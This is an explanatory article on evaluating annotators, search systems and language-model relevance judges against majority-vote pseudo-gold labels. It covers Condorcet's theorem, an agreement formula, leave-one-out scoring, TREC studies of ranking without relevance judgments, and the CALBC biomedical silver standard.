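# Scoring annotators against the majority vote of automatic systems when there are no expert labels

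## How a vote becomes an answer key, and what it does to scores

Evaluators in machine learning, medicine and the social sciences often need to know how accurately an *annotator* labels items, for example when marking emails as spam or not, identifying the gene a sentence mentions, or judging whether a spot on a lung scan looks malignant. An annotator is anything that assigns labels, whether a person, a program or a large language model. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) uses an equally broad category, which includes humans, sensors, laboratory tests and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). To measure accuracy, evaluators usually have the annotator label items that already have trusted labels, then count the matches.

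*Expert gold labels* are labels that qualified people made by following guidelines and that the evaluator treats as correct. Where none exist, evaluators often run several automatic systems on the data and combine the outputs into a substitute reference, called *pseudo-gold labels*. Depending on the field, authors also call these a silver standard, inferred ground truth or, in research on search engines, pseudo-relevance judgments. A *voter* is a system whose output helps to form the pseudo-gold labels. The simplest way to combine outputs is the *majority vote*, which gives an item the label most voters chose, or accepts a label once a set number of voters agree. Evaluators then score annotators against the vote, and very often those annotators are the voters themselves.

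### Why evaluators turn to a vote

Expert labels are expensive and slow to collect, and the supply of experts does not grow with the data. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) describes this problem in search engine research, where evaluators rely on people to judge which documents are relevant to a query and want to test systems at the scale at which people will use them. Document collections grew faster than judges could label them. In at least one round of TREC, the evaluation series that the US standards institute NIST runs for search technology, a shortage of labels compromised the results.

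Social scientists who work with large news archives or collections of social media posts have the same problem. De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) argue in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* that coding so much text by hand is impractical, which leaves researchers with no benchmark for checking their automatic labels.

Sometimes money can't buy reliable expert labels. Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, wanted to detect small volcanoes in radar images of Venus from the Magellan spacecraft. Nobody could check on site, and the scientists who labelled the images by eye gave subjective, noisy answers, so the researchers had to infer the truth from several imperfect opinions. Expert labels can also be incomplete. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, sorted the comments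 in scientific peer reviews into 23 kinds and found that one reviewer covers about five of them, while all the reviewers of a paper together cover about nine. An automatic reviewer that raises a valid point outside those nine looks wrong when compared with the human reviews.

### From outputs to a score

Jung and Lease call the standard procedure "combine and score". The evaluator merges the outputs into one set of labels, then grades every annotator against it as though experts had written it.

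The first step is to collect the systems' outputs. In a current protocol for language models, by de-Marcos and colleagues, the researcher drafts a codebook with a closed list of mutually exclusive labels and gives the same instructions to 10 to 15 models, preferably from different developers. The models see no worked examples and run at temperature zero to make their answers as repeatable as possible. Before any voting, the researcher computes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance (1 means perfect agreement, 0 about what chance would produce). If alpha is 0.6 or lower, the researcher goes back and revises the instructions or the choice of models.

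Next the evaluator matches the outputs. This is simple when each item gets one label from a fixed list, but it takes judgment when annotators mark stretches of text or return lists of results. If one program marks "breast cancer" and another marks only "cancer", the evaluator has to decide whether they cast the same vote. A strict rule can leave no majority for a disease that both programs found.

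For a two-class task, where each label is either 1 (relevant, for example) or 0, Jung and Lease's voting rule averages the voters' labels for an item and assigns 1 if the average reaches a threshold *t*, normally one half. At *t* = 0 every item counts as relevant, and above *t* = 1 none does. Between these values, raising the threshold gives fewer positives, with more votes required for each. The rule counts all voters equally, though some methods weight them by their estimated reliability.

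A majority vote needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can bias the answer key. Jung and Lease break ties at random. De-Marcos and colleagues break them alphabetically, so in a test task with the labels "background", "method" and "result", every tie involving "background" goes to "background". An odd number of voters prevents ties only when there are two labels. With nine voters and three labels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, still had ties on 0.4 to 1.1 percent of items, and broke them with a hash function, which behaves like a coin toss but gives the same answer on every run. Deng and colleagues, with six models voting, require four votes for a label and count a three-three split as 0.5.

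Last comes the scoring. The *agreement score* is the share of items on which an annotator matches the pseudo-gold labels. Against expert labels the same calculation gives accuracy. Where one class matters more than the other, evaluators use different measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the items an annotator marked positive that really are positive.
- *Recall* is the share of the real positives that the annotator marked.
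- *Specificity* is the share of the real negatives that the annotator left unmarked.
- The *F-measure*, or F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either one is low.

If there are 80 real positives and a program marks 50 items as positive, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 80 percent, its recall is 50 percent and its F-measure (F1) is about 62 percent. Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

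When annotators are scored against pseudo-gold labels, "real" in those definitions means "according to the vote". Suppose 100 items are actually positive and a strict vote accepts only the 70 most obvious. A perfect annotator marks all 100 and gets a precision of 70 percent, because the other 30 correct answers count as false alarms. A cautious annotator that marks only those 70 gets 100 percent on every measure.

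To test whether a vote can stand in for expert labels, researchers take a dataset that has both, score the annotators each way, and compare the results. *Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line. *Kendall's tau* compares rankings. It is the number of annotator pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten annotators make 45 pairs, so three swapped pairs give a tau of 39/45, about 0.87. Jung and Lease point out that Pearson's correlation is much more sensitive than tau to how far the best and worst systems lie from the rest, because the worst system ranks last whether it is ten times or a hundred times worse than the others.

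### When a vote is better than its voters

The case for trusting a vote rests on Condorcet's 1785 theorem about groups that decide by majority between two options, one of them correct. In its modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem requires voters to be competent and independent. Competent voters are each right with the same probability, above one half. Voters are independent if whether one is right has no bearing on the chance that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows through odd numbers.

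If three independent voters are each 80 percent accurate, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right in either case, so it is 89.6 percent accurate, nearly ten points better than any single voter. With five such voters the majority is 94.2 percent accurate, and with nine it is 98.0 percent. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding more voters makes the majority less accurate.

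Panels of programs satisfy the competence condition more easily than the independence condition. According to the encyclopedia entry, votes are not necessarily independent just because the voters never influenced one another. Two programs that run on separate machines and exchange nothing can still fail on the same items if they learned from the same data, use the same dictionary, or meet the same misleading sentence. Such common causes usually produce *error correlation*, the tendency of two annotators to be wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates predict.

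The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when voters' errors are correlated, a majority vote can have a higher error rate than the average voter, though never more than twice as high. Suppose three voters label the same 100 items and each makes 20 mistakes, 60 in all. The vote is wrong only on items where at least two voters are wrong, so 60 mistakes can make it wrong on at most 30 items. In that worst case, three voters with 80 percent accuracy produce an answer key with 70 percent accuracy.

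More typically, shared errors limit how accurate the vote can become. Suppose one item in ten misleads every voter in the same way, and the voters err independently on the rest, with each voter 80 percent accurate overall. A majority vote of three is then 86.9 percent accurate, not much below the independent case. But adding voters can never raise the accuracy above 90 percent, because every new voter is also wrong on the misleading items. As the encyclopedia entry describes in general terms, considering each kind of item separately can restore independence, but the voters will then do worse than a coin flip on some kinds, which violates the theorem's other condition.

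### The agreement formula

The theorem concerns the quality of the vote. It takes a short derivation to get from that to the quality of the annotators, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

Let *a* be the annotator's accuracy and *r* the accuracy of the reference, both measured against the truth. In a two-class task the annotator and the reference agree in two situations, when both are right and when both are wrong, since with only two labels any two wrong answers are the same answer. If their errors were independent, the first would happen with probability *ar* and the second with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). In general they are not. Let *c* be the covariance between the two being right, that is, the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds *ar*. The probability that both are wrong is 1 − *a* − *r* plus the probability that both are right, which works out to (1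 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *c*. The same *c* enters both terms, and the sum is

agreement score = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + 2*c*

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation in terms of errors, where agreement equals one minus both error rates plus twice the rate at which both annotators are wrong. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) disputes how they solved their equations for independent classifiers but accepts the general equations as correct. With more than two classes the formula needs an adjustment, because two annotators can both be wrong and still disagree. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, the term for both being wrong is divided by the number of classes minus one.

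When *c* = 0, as for an outside annotator (one scored against the vote but not included in it) whose errors are unrelated to the voters' errors, the formula becomes (1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*a*, a straight line in *a*. As long as *r* is above one half, a better annotator gets a higher score, so the ranking is preserved, but the gaps between annotators shrink. With a reference that is 89.6 percent accurate, the slope is 0.792, and a true gap of ten points shows up as about eight. With a reference at 60 percent, the slope is 0.2, and annotators at 80 and 90 percent score 56 and 58, a difference that sampling noise on a thousand items can easily hide. With a reference at 50 percent, the slope is zero and every annotator scores 50.

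This is how a study can report a near-perfect correlation between pseudo-gold and expert scores while every score is off. A straight line gives a Pearson correlation of 1 and a tau of 1, however much it flattens the scale. Someone choosing the best of ten systems can tolerate this compression, but someone who must certify that a system is 95 percent accurate cannot, at least without knowing *r*. If *r* is known, one can invert the line and recover *a*. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) studies this favourable case, with a known mislabelling rate and independent errors, and finds that surprisingly few noisily labelled items can be worth one perfectly labelled item.

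Su objects to settling on one answer key because a hard decision about each label produces errors that carry through into everything calculated from it. He compares the job to grading a quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants who have poor handwriting. The student's own answers also contain information about the right ones, so the grader should use both to estimate the grade directly, with a margin of uncertainty. His method does this, but it must be given a model of how often and in what way each labeler errs.

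When *c* differs between annotators, the formula can rank them in the wrong order. This happens if the worse annotator's covariance with the reference exceeds the better one's by more than (*r* − ½) times the true margin between them. With *r* at 0.896 and a true margin of five points, a covariance difference of 0.02 is enough, which is small, as the next example shows.

Scoring against the vote instead of the truth can change an annotator's result only on items where the vote is wrong. No annotator's score is therefore off by more than the vote's error rate, 1 − *r*, and two annotators can swap ranks only if their true accuracies lie within 2(1 − *r*) of each other. Lam and Stork also derived bounds for the dependent case. De-Marcos and colleagues tested their protocol on four public benchmarks that have human labels. The best result for the vote of eleven models was a macro F1 of 0.987,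 on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types. A vote that good can distort scores only slightly. The models had more trouble classifying why one scientific paper cites another, which is the kind of task where an evaluator would most want a reliable key.

### Two panels, worked through

When the three independent voters, each 80 percent accurate, are scored against their own majority vote, each scores 84 percent. A voter disagrees with the majority only when the other two agree on a different label. This happens when the voter is right and both others are wrong (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032), or when the voter is wrong and both others are right (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128), for a total of 16 percent. The majority vote is correct 89.6 percent of the time, so a perfect outside annotator scores 89.6 percent. An outside annotator who is 80 percent accurate, with independent errors, scores 73.8 percent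 (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104).

Two equally accurate annotators therefore score ten points apart only because one annotator's votes helped decide the answer key. An annotator who didn't vote would need a true accuracy of about 93 percent to match the score of a voter whose true accuracy is 80 percent.

De-Marcos and colleagues recommend scoring each model against the consensus and write that this "avoids circularity", since the consensus comes from all the models. The three-voter panel shows that this isn't true in general, but the size of the effect depends on the size of the panel. A voter gains from its own vote only on items where the others are evenly split. For a voter with accuracy *a*, the gain is 2*a*(1 − *a*) times the probability of such a split. With three voters at 80 percent accuracy, the others split on 32 percent of items and the gain is 10.2 points. With eleven independent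 voters, the others split on 2.6 percent and the gain is below one point. The claim is therefore nearly true for a large panel if the voters are independent, but Kohli reports that nine language models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

The second panel shows an extreme case. It again has three voters that are each 80 percent accurate, but two of them are copies of each other, as when one company sells the same model under two names. The copies always agree, so the majority vote always matches their labels and they score 100 percent. The third voter is just as accurate but scores 68 percent, because it agrees with the copies only when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04). A perfect annotator scores 80 percent, 20 points below the copies, because the vote is wrong on a fifth of the items.

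In the formula, the copies have *c* = 0.16, the largest value possible at that accuracy, and the third voter has *c* = 0. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) makes the same point about estimating a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with an ensemble (a group of models with pooled predictions). If the two agree too often, the estimate is too high.

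The copies also expose a weakness in two common precautions. De-Marcos and colleagues treat a low score against the consensus as a sign of an outlier, and suggest that the scores could be used to prune the panel. In this example, that would remove the third voter, the only one with any evidence the copies lack. De-Marcos and colleagues also treat an alpha above 0.8 as a sign of strong reliability, but a panel made up only of copies has an alpha of 1. They say elsewhere that agreement does not imply validity.

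Voters are rarely exact copies of one another. The panel whose voters are all misled by the same one item in ten is closer to what happens in practice. Each voter is still 80 percent accurate but scores 91.1 percent, because the key counts the voters' shared errors as correct. A perfect annotator scores 86.9 percent. Adding voters narrows the gap, but even with an unlimited number, the 80 percent voter and the perfect annotator would tie at 90 percent. At that point no single vote affects the key, so an outsider who makes the same shared errors gets the same credit for them as a panel member, while an outsider who errs on other items does not.

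### Leaving out the voter being scored

The obvious way to stop annotators from grading themselves is a *leave-one-out reference*, a vote formed from every voter except the one being scored. Each voter is then scored against a slightly different key. The idea is old. Su reports that Smyth and colleagues tested each scientist's volcano labels against labels inferred from all the other scientists. *ConfTriage* (2026), a framework for judging lung nodules with language models, defines a version for radiologists who rate how malignant a nodule looks. It sets one reader aside, takes the median of the remaining ratings, and calls the nodule malignant if the median is above 3 and benign if it is below. Nodules with a median of exactly 3 are dropped, which makes the test somewhat easier, since these are presumably the harder cases. Deng and colleagues score each of six language models against the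 consensus of the other five.

Leaving out one of three voters leaves two, and a coin toss settles their disagreements. The table gives the expected scores, in percent, for the panels above. Outside annotators are scored against the same two-voter references, and their scores are averaged over the three possible pairs. "Independent" means that an outside annotator's errors are unrelated to the voters' errors.

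| Panel | Annotator | True accuracy | Against the full vote | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent voters | Each voter | 80 | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| | Independent outsider | 80 | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| | Perfect outsider | 100 | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| Two copies and a third voter | Each copy | 80 | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| | Third voter | 80 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | Perfect outsider | 100 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Three voters misled together on 10% of items | Each voter | 80 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
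| | Independent outsider | 80 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| | Perfect outsider | 100 | 86.9 | 80.0 |

The repair works for independent voters, removing their ten-point advantage over equally accurate outsiders. It fails for the copies, because each copy's duplicate still contributes to the reference. The copies still score 16 points higher than an equally accurate annotator, and higher than a perfect one. Voters misled by the same items also still score about two points higher than a perfect annotator.

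Leave-one-out scoring has drawbacks even where it works. A smaller panel makes a less accurate key, so all the scores drop and bunch together. Scoring the voters on leave-one-out references and the outsiders on the full vote reverses the bias, giving the independent outsider 73.8 against the voter's 68. The best voter is also scored against the least accurate key, because that key leaves out its own good answers. If three independent voters have accuracies of 90, 70 and 70 percent, the full vote gives them 87, 79 and 79. Leave-one-out gives them 66, 62 and 62, which keeps the order but shrinks the true 20-point gap to four points.

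Using the pattern of agreement to detect copies and discount them can fail. Platanios and colleagues showed that if three classifiers make independent errors and all beat chance, their three pairwise agreement rates determine each one's error rate exactly. The three independent voters agree pairwise on 68 percent of items, and the equations correctly give each an error rate of 20 percent. For the panel with copies, the agreement rates are 100, 68 and 68 percent, and the same equations give an error rate of zero for the copies and 32 percent for the third voter.

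Agreement rates alone can't always determine how accurate annotators are. Two perfect annotators and a third who is right 68 percent of the time would produce the same agreement rates as two identical annotators at 80 percent and an independent third at 80. Three annotators yield four agreement rates, one for each pair and one for the trio, but have seven unknown error rates, counting the rates at which they err together. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which errors are as independent as possible, and on two real datasets their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth. One of these datasets came from a system whose classifiers used different evidence about a phrase, such as its spelling or the words around it, which probably helped. When two annotators are copies, the most independent solution treats them as perfect. Su cites a 2018 comparison by Holodnak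 and colleagues in which techniques that assume independence estimated accuracy less reliably as the labelers became more dependent. To tell the two panels apart, an evaluator needs the right answers for some of the items where the copies and the third annotator disagree, and the votes don't provide them.

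## Search engines ranked without relevance judgments

TREC's archive is well suited to checking a vote against human labels because, for the same queries, it holds both the lists that dozens of search systems returned and the relevance judgments of people who read the documents. Since 2001, researchers have used it to test how well they can rank search systems without the human judgments.

### How TREC scores a search system

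In a typical competition, the organisers give every team the same document collection and 50 *topics*, each describing something a user wants to find out. For each topic, a team's system returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents. TREC calls a system's lists for all the topics a *run*, and a team may submit several runs.

The collections hold hundreds of thousands of documents, too many for anyone to judge in full. Spoerri (2007), in *Using the structure of overlap between search results to rank retrieval systems*, describes a workaround called *pooling*. The organisers merge the top 100 documents from each run, and an assessor decides which documents in this pool are relevant. Everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. Pooling still takes a lot of reading. Carterette and Allan, in *Research Methodology in Studies of Assessor Effort for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, found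 that the 129 runs in TREC-8 produced an average of 2,336 different documents per topic, of which 94 were relevant. Over 50 topics, that makes nearly 117,000 decisions.

The usual score is *average precision*. It averages the precision at each relevant document in a ranked list, counting zero for each relevant document missing from the list. If a system returns three documents and the only relevant documents are the first and third, the precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 5/6. A run's rank depends on its *mean average precision*, the mean of this score over all topics.

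A pool can be unfair to a system that did not contribute to it, since assessors may never judge the best documents that system finds. Slides from CLEF, a European evaluation forum, describe a check called "Leave Out Uniques". The evaluator removes the relevant documents that only one team found, rescores all the runs, and measures how much that team's scores drop.

### Drawing the relevant documents at random

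In *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) started from the fact that assessors disagree about which documents are relevant, yet swapping one assessor's labels for another's hardly changes how the systems rank. They therefore chose documents at random to count as relevant, instead of using an assessor, and called the resulting labels *pseudo-relevance judgments*.

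*A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure for ranking search engines without relevance judgments. The evaluator pools the top documents from all runs (the systems' ranked results) but keeps the duplicates, so a document that *x* runs returned appears *x* times. The evaluator then draws entries from the pool at random, treats them as the relevant documents, and scores every run against them. This is repeated 50 times and the scores are averaged. The original version set the size of the draw from the true number of relevant documents, which an evaluator without labels wouldn't know. Hauff and colleagues found that drawing a small fixed percentage worked about as well.

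Keeping duplicates in the pool makes the random draw work like a vote. Suppose the evaluator draws a tenth of the entries. A document with one copy in the pool has a 10 percent chance of being labeled relevant. With five copies the chance is about 41 percent, with ten 65 percent, with twenty 88 percent, and with *x* copies about 1 − 0.9^*x*. Averaged over repeated draws, a document's credit depends on how many runs returned it. Seven copies give slightly better than even odds, though seven is far short of a majority of 129 runs, so the draw acts as a lenient vote with no sharp threshold. Without the duplicates, a document that one run returned would count as much as one that a hundred runs returned. According to Spoerri, keeping them brought the largest improvement of any variation that Soboroff and colleagues tried.

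Spoerri reports that the Kendall's tau between the random-selection method's ranking and the official one ranged from 0.37 in TREC-7 to 0.49 in TREC-5. The method therefore put between a quarter and a third of all pairs of systems in the wrong order. That is a respectable result for a method that doesn't require anyone to read the documents, but it ranked the top systems, which an evaluator most wants to identify, together with the poor ones.

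### Popularity instead of performance

Aslam and Savell (2003) offered an explanation in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems in the Absence of Relevance Judgments*. They measured the overlap between two systems by dividing the number of documents both returned by the number at least one returned, now usually called the *Jaccard measure*. Two systems that return 100 documents each and share 40 have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. A system's score is its average overlap with all the other systems.

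They computed this score for the runs of five competitions and compared it with the human ranking and with the random draws of Soboroff and colleagues.

| Competition | Overlap score vs human ranking (tau) | Random draws vs human ranking (tau) | Overlap score vs random draws (tau) | Overlap score vs random draws (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| TREC-5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
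| TREC-6 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| TREC-7 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| TREC-8 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The two methods agree with each other much more closely than either agrees with the assessors. Aslam and Savell concluded that both rank systems by "popularity" rather than "performance".

Their overlap score also leaves out the system being scored, whereas in the random draws each run helps to choose the documents it is scored against. Since the results are so close, the main problem with these large pools must be correlated errors rather than self-voting.

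Popularity partly tracks quality because different systems tend to find the same relevant documents but different irrelevant ones, a pattern Carterette and Allan take from earlier work by Lee. They argue that a method without any labels should therefore score well above a tau of zero on TREC data, and that a positive correlation alone proves little. They also show that a poor answer key can still rank systems passably. Their method used the runs' preferences between pairs of documents to estimate the probability that each document was relevant. Among documents with an estimated probability of at least 90 percent, assessors had marked 55 percent as relevant in TREC-3 and only 23 percent in TREC-8, though the share of relevant documents generally rose with the estimated probability.

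Scoring systems by the popularity of the documents they return misjudges the best systems, because a system can only be much better than the others by returning relevant documents that they miss. Suppose almost every system returns the same 16 documents for a topic. Eight are relevant, and the other eight only contain the words of the query. All 16 count as relevant under the majority vote, so an ordinary system gets a precision of 100 percent when its real precision is 50 percent. A better system returns the eight easy relevant documents and eight relevant ones that no other system found. Its real precision is 100 percent, but its precision measured against the vote is 50 percent. In terms of the agreement formula, only the ordinary system shares the key's errors.

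In the early TREC competitions, the best runs were *manual* runs, which people had helped to make, and they were very different from the rest. Hauff and colleagues note that four people spent more than 100 hours judging documents for the winning run in TREC-6. Aslam and Savell called the lower scores that runs got for being different a "tyranny of the masses", and suggested using a modest number of human judgments to correct them.

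### Attempts at a better vote

Spoerri argued that teams' multiple runs distort such rankings because runs from the same team are often near copies, which inflate each other's overlap with the field. He kept one run per team, put the systems into random groups of five, and measured the share of each system's documents that no other system in its group had returned. A smaller share indicated a better system. When he compared TREC-8 systems with others of similar quality, about 20 percent of a top-five system's documents were unique to it, compared with roughly 70 percent for a bottom-five system. He reported much higher correlations with the official ranking than earlier methods.

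Two of his choices made the task easier. He ranked only automatic runs with short queries, which excluded the manual runs that had caused most of the trouble. He also kept only the run with the highest mean average precision from each team, which can't be identified without human labels, as Sakai and Lin (2010) point out in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*. They repeated his method with each team's first run by file name. Its tau against the human ranking of teams averaged 0.43 over five datasets, compared with 0.71 for counting how many of the same runs had returned each document.

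Sakai and Lin's main experiment tested how well each method ranked all the runs in two datasets from TREC and three from NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation forum. The simplest method counted how many runs returned each document in their top 30 and treated the 30 percent of pooled documents with the highest counts as relevant. With runs scored by average precision, it reached an average tau of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the random draws, 0.73 for a more laborious method that compares every pair of documents, and 0.68 for Aslam and Savell's overlap score. The only refinement that clearly changed the result was Nuray and Can's proposal to let only the most unusual half of the runs vote, which reduced tau to 0.51. Keeping one run per team didn't help the simple count either, since it ranked the teams slightly better when all the runs voted.

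Earlier studies found that the best systems were seriously underrated, but Sakai and Lin did not. They suspected that their datasets contained no truly novel runs, and suggested that a majority vote might work better once a competition has matured and the teams have converged on similar techniques.

Hauff and colleagues tested a broader set of 16 TREC competitions. The random draws of 2001 had the highest tau of four methods on nine of them, and Spoerri's method beat them on only three. The study also recorded where the random draws placed the run that the human labels ranked first:

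| Competition | Best run | Tau, all runs | Estimated rank of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 | manual | 0.44 | 57 of 73 |
| TREC-8 | manual | 0.54 | 113 of 129 |
| Cross-language 2001 | automatic | 0.70 | 2 of 47 |
| Terabyte 2004 | automatic | 0.71 | 30 of 70 |
| Terabyte 2005 | automatic | 0.66 | 32 of 58 |
| Genomics 2007 | manual | 0.56 | 1 of 66 |
| Relevance feedback 2008 | manual | 0.56 | 65 of 117 |

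TREC-8 and Genomics 2007 have nearly the same tau, but the vote ranked the TREC-8 winner close to the bottom and the Genomics winner first. Hauff and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of human work in the winning run; the genomics team had only reworded its queries by hand. They conclude that automatic evaluation can identify the best run when people contributed little to that run. The Terabyte competitions, which used a large web collection, don't fit that conclusion well, because their winners were fully automatic and the vote still ranked one of them in the lower half.

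The vote also worked much better for some topics than for others. On TREC-6, tau for a single topic ranged from −0.11 to 0.82. When Hauff and colleagues used the human labels to pick the most helpful topics, tau rose by 14 to 60 percent, depending on the competition. Picking topics without the labels, by estimating which were easiest, gave small and inconsistent gains.

Sakai and Lin found that the vote predicted the NTCIR rankings better than the TREC ones. But NTCIR shows its assessors the pooled documents sorted mainly by how many runs returned them. Assessors who know or sense this order may judge popular documents more leniently, in which case the human labels would partly reflect the vote. Sakai and Lin leave open whether this happens. They did find that popular documents were also more often relevant in the TREC data, where assessors see documents in order of ID number.

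Besides ranking systems, evaluators test whether one is significantly better than another. Of the team pairs that differed significantly under the simple count, human labels confirmed 82 to 100 percent at NTCIR and 68 to 81 percent at TREC. Sakai and Lin proposed using the vote to give participants a forecast while they wait for their scores, which in one NTCIR task had taken from August to late November 2006. NTCIR adopted the idea for a later round.

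### Relevance labels from language models

Evaluators can now have a language model read the query and the document and grade the relevance, so the answer key no longer depends on how many runs returned a document. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that labels from UMBRELA, a tool that does this, could replace fully manual labels for scoring whole runs, although the human assessors were stricter. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a new task in which teams submit relevance labels on a scale from 0 to 4, alongside the assessors' own.

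Automatic labels still rank the top systems less reliably than the rest. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on five years of TREC data. When runs were ranked by average precision, the rankings from the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.62 to 0.85. A version of tau that gives more weight to mistakes near the top was only 0.49 to 0.72, and some runs moved by more than 40 places. The human and GPT-4 labels covered different topics, so part of this movement comes from the change of topics rather than the labeller.

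In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2025) rejects the practice that his own lottery anticipated. He argues that if a language model makes the judgments, no system can be measured as better than that model. A system loses points for finding relevant documents that the model fails to recognise, as the best manual runs did in the 1990s.

A newer worry is that the judge may be closely related to the systems it ranks. Many search engines now use a *re-ranker*, a model that reorders the documents found by a faster method, often BM25, a formula based on matching words. A re-ranker and a relevance judge do nearly the same job, and one model can do both. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tried this with Jev, a model that returns structured decisions instead of text. On two collections that experts had labelled,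 Jev's labels ranked the systems almost as the experts' did, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93. However, none of the 31 systems in that test used Jev, so the result can't show whether Jev would favour systems that use it.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) examines whether language-model judges favour rankers built on language models. Three Gemini models graded seven such re-rankers, along with BM25 and some "oracle" lists sorted by the human labels. The rankings were scored with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting the most relevant documents first. On the TREC 2019 data, the perfect oracle list scored 0.89 with human labels, and the best re-ranker, itself built on Gemini, scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the oracle list scored 0.86 and the re-ranker 0.95. The paper takes this reversal as clear evidence of bias toward language-model rankers.

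That comparison is weak because the oracle list was sorted by the same human labels that then graded it, which gave it the kind of advantage a system has when it is scored against a vote it took part in. The reversal shows that Gemini and the assessors disagree about documents, which doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini favours related models. BM25 is a fairer comparison, and the bias disappears there. The Gemini re-ranker led BM25 by 0.24 under both the human labels and Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The ordering of the re-rankers on the 2020 data is better evidence of favouritism. The Gemini re-ranker came third of the seven under the human labels and first under all three Gemini judges.

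*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight re-rankers from three model families as judges and had each of them grade all eight, plus BM25. On runs that teams had submitted to TREC, the judges' rankings agreed well with the assessors', with a tau of 0.78 to 0.94 when runs were scored by mean average precision. But each judge tended to give its highest scores to itself and to others in its own family. Judges from the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families also rated each other's re-rankers far above those from Rank1, a family that writes out its reasoning before deciding.

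Meng and colleagues think the human labels understate Rank1's quality, because TREC's assessors had judged only 76 to 85 percent of the documents in the top ten of its smallest version, and unjudged documents count as irrelevant. For the smaller RankLLaMA model, they had judged 96 to 99 percent. The self-preference is easier to establish. Under the human labels, the two RankLLaMA models were within 0.01 of each other in mean average precision on each of the three datasets that Meng and colleagues checked, but when either model acted as judge, it ranked itself first and the other second.

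## Biomedical names tagged by vote: the CALBC silver standard

In the TREC studies, systems voted on whole documents, so it was always clear when two votes were for the same thing. Programs that mark names inside a text can find the same name but disagree about where it begins and ends. CALBC (Collaborative Annotation of a Large Biomedical Corpus) was the first large project to combine the output of such programs into pseudo-gold labels. Its researchers called the result a *silver standard corpus*.

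### Four taggers and a matching rule

A *tagger* is a program that finds names in a text and assigns each one a type. CALBC used four types: genes and proteins, chemicals and drugs, diseases, and species. Genes and proteins share a type because scientists often use one name for a gene and the protein it produces. The project searched Medline, a database of biomedical research articles, for "immunology" and drew 150,000 abstracts at random from the roughly one million results (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2010, *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*).

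Four partners contributed taggers: the European Bioinformatics Institute, Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, a language-technology laboratory at the University of Jena, and the company Linguamatics. Three looked words up in dictionaries of known names and took extra steps to improve the matches, while the fourth combined dictionaries with machine learning (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011, *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard*).

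To decide whether two taggers had marked the same name, the project compared their marks sentence by sentence. Each word received a weight, its *inverse document frequency*, which is high for words that occur in few abstracts and close to zero for words that occur in nearly all of them. Suppose one tagger marks two words with weights *f*₁ and *f*₂, and another marks the same two words plus a third with weight *f*₃. The *cosine similarity* of the two marks is

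√(*f*₁² + *f*₂²) / √(*f*₁² + *f*₂² + *f*₃²)

The similarity equals 1 if the extra word has zero weight, and it falls as that weight increases. The project treated two marks as the same name if their similarity was above 0.98.

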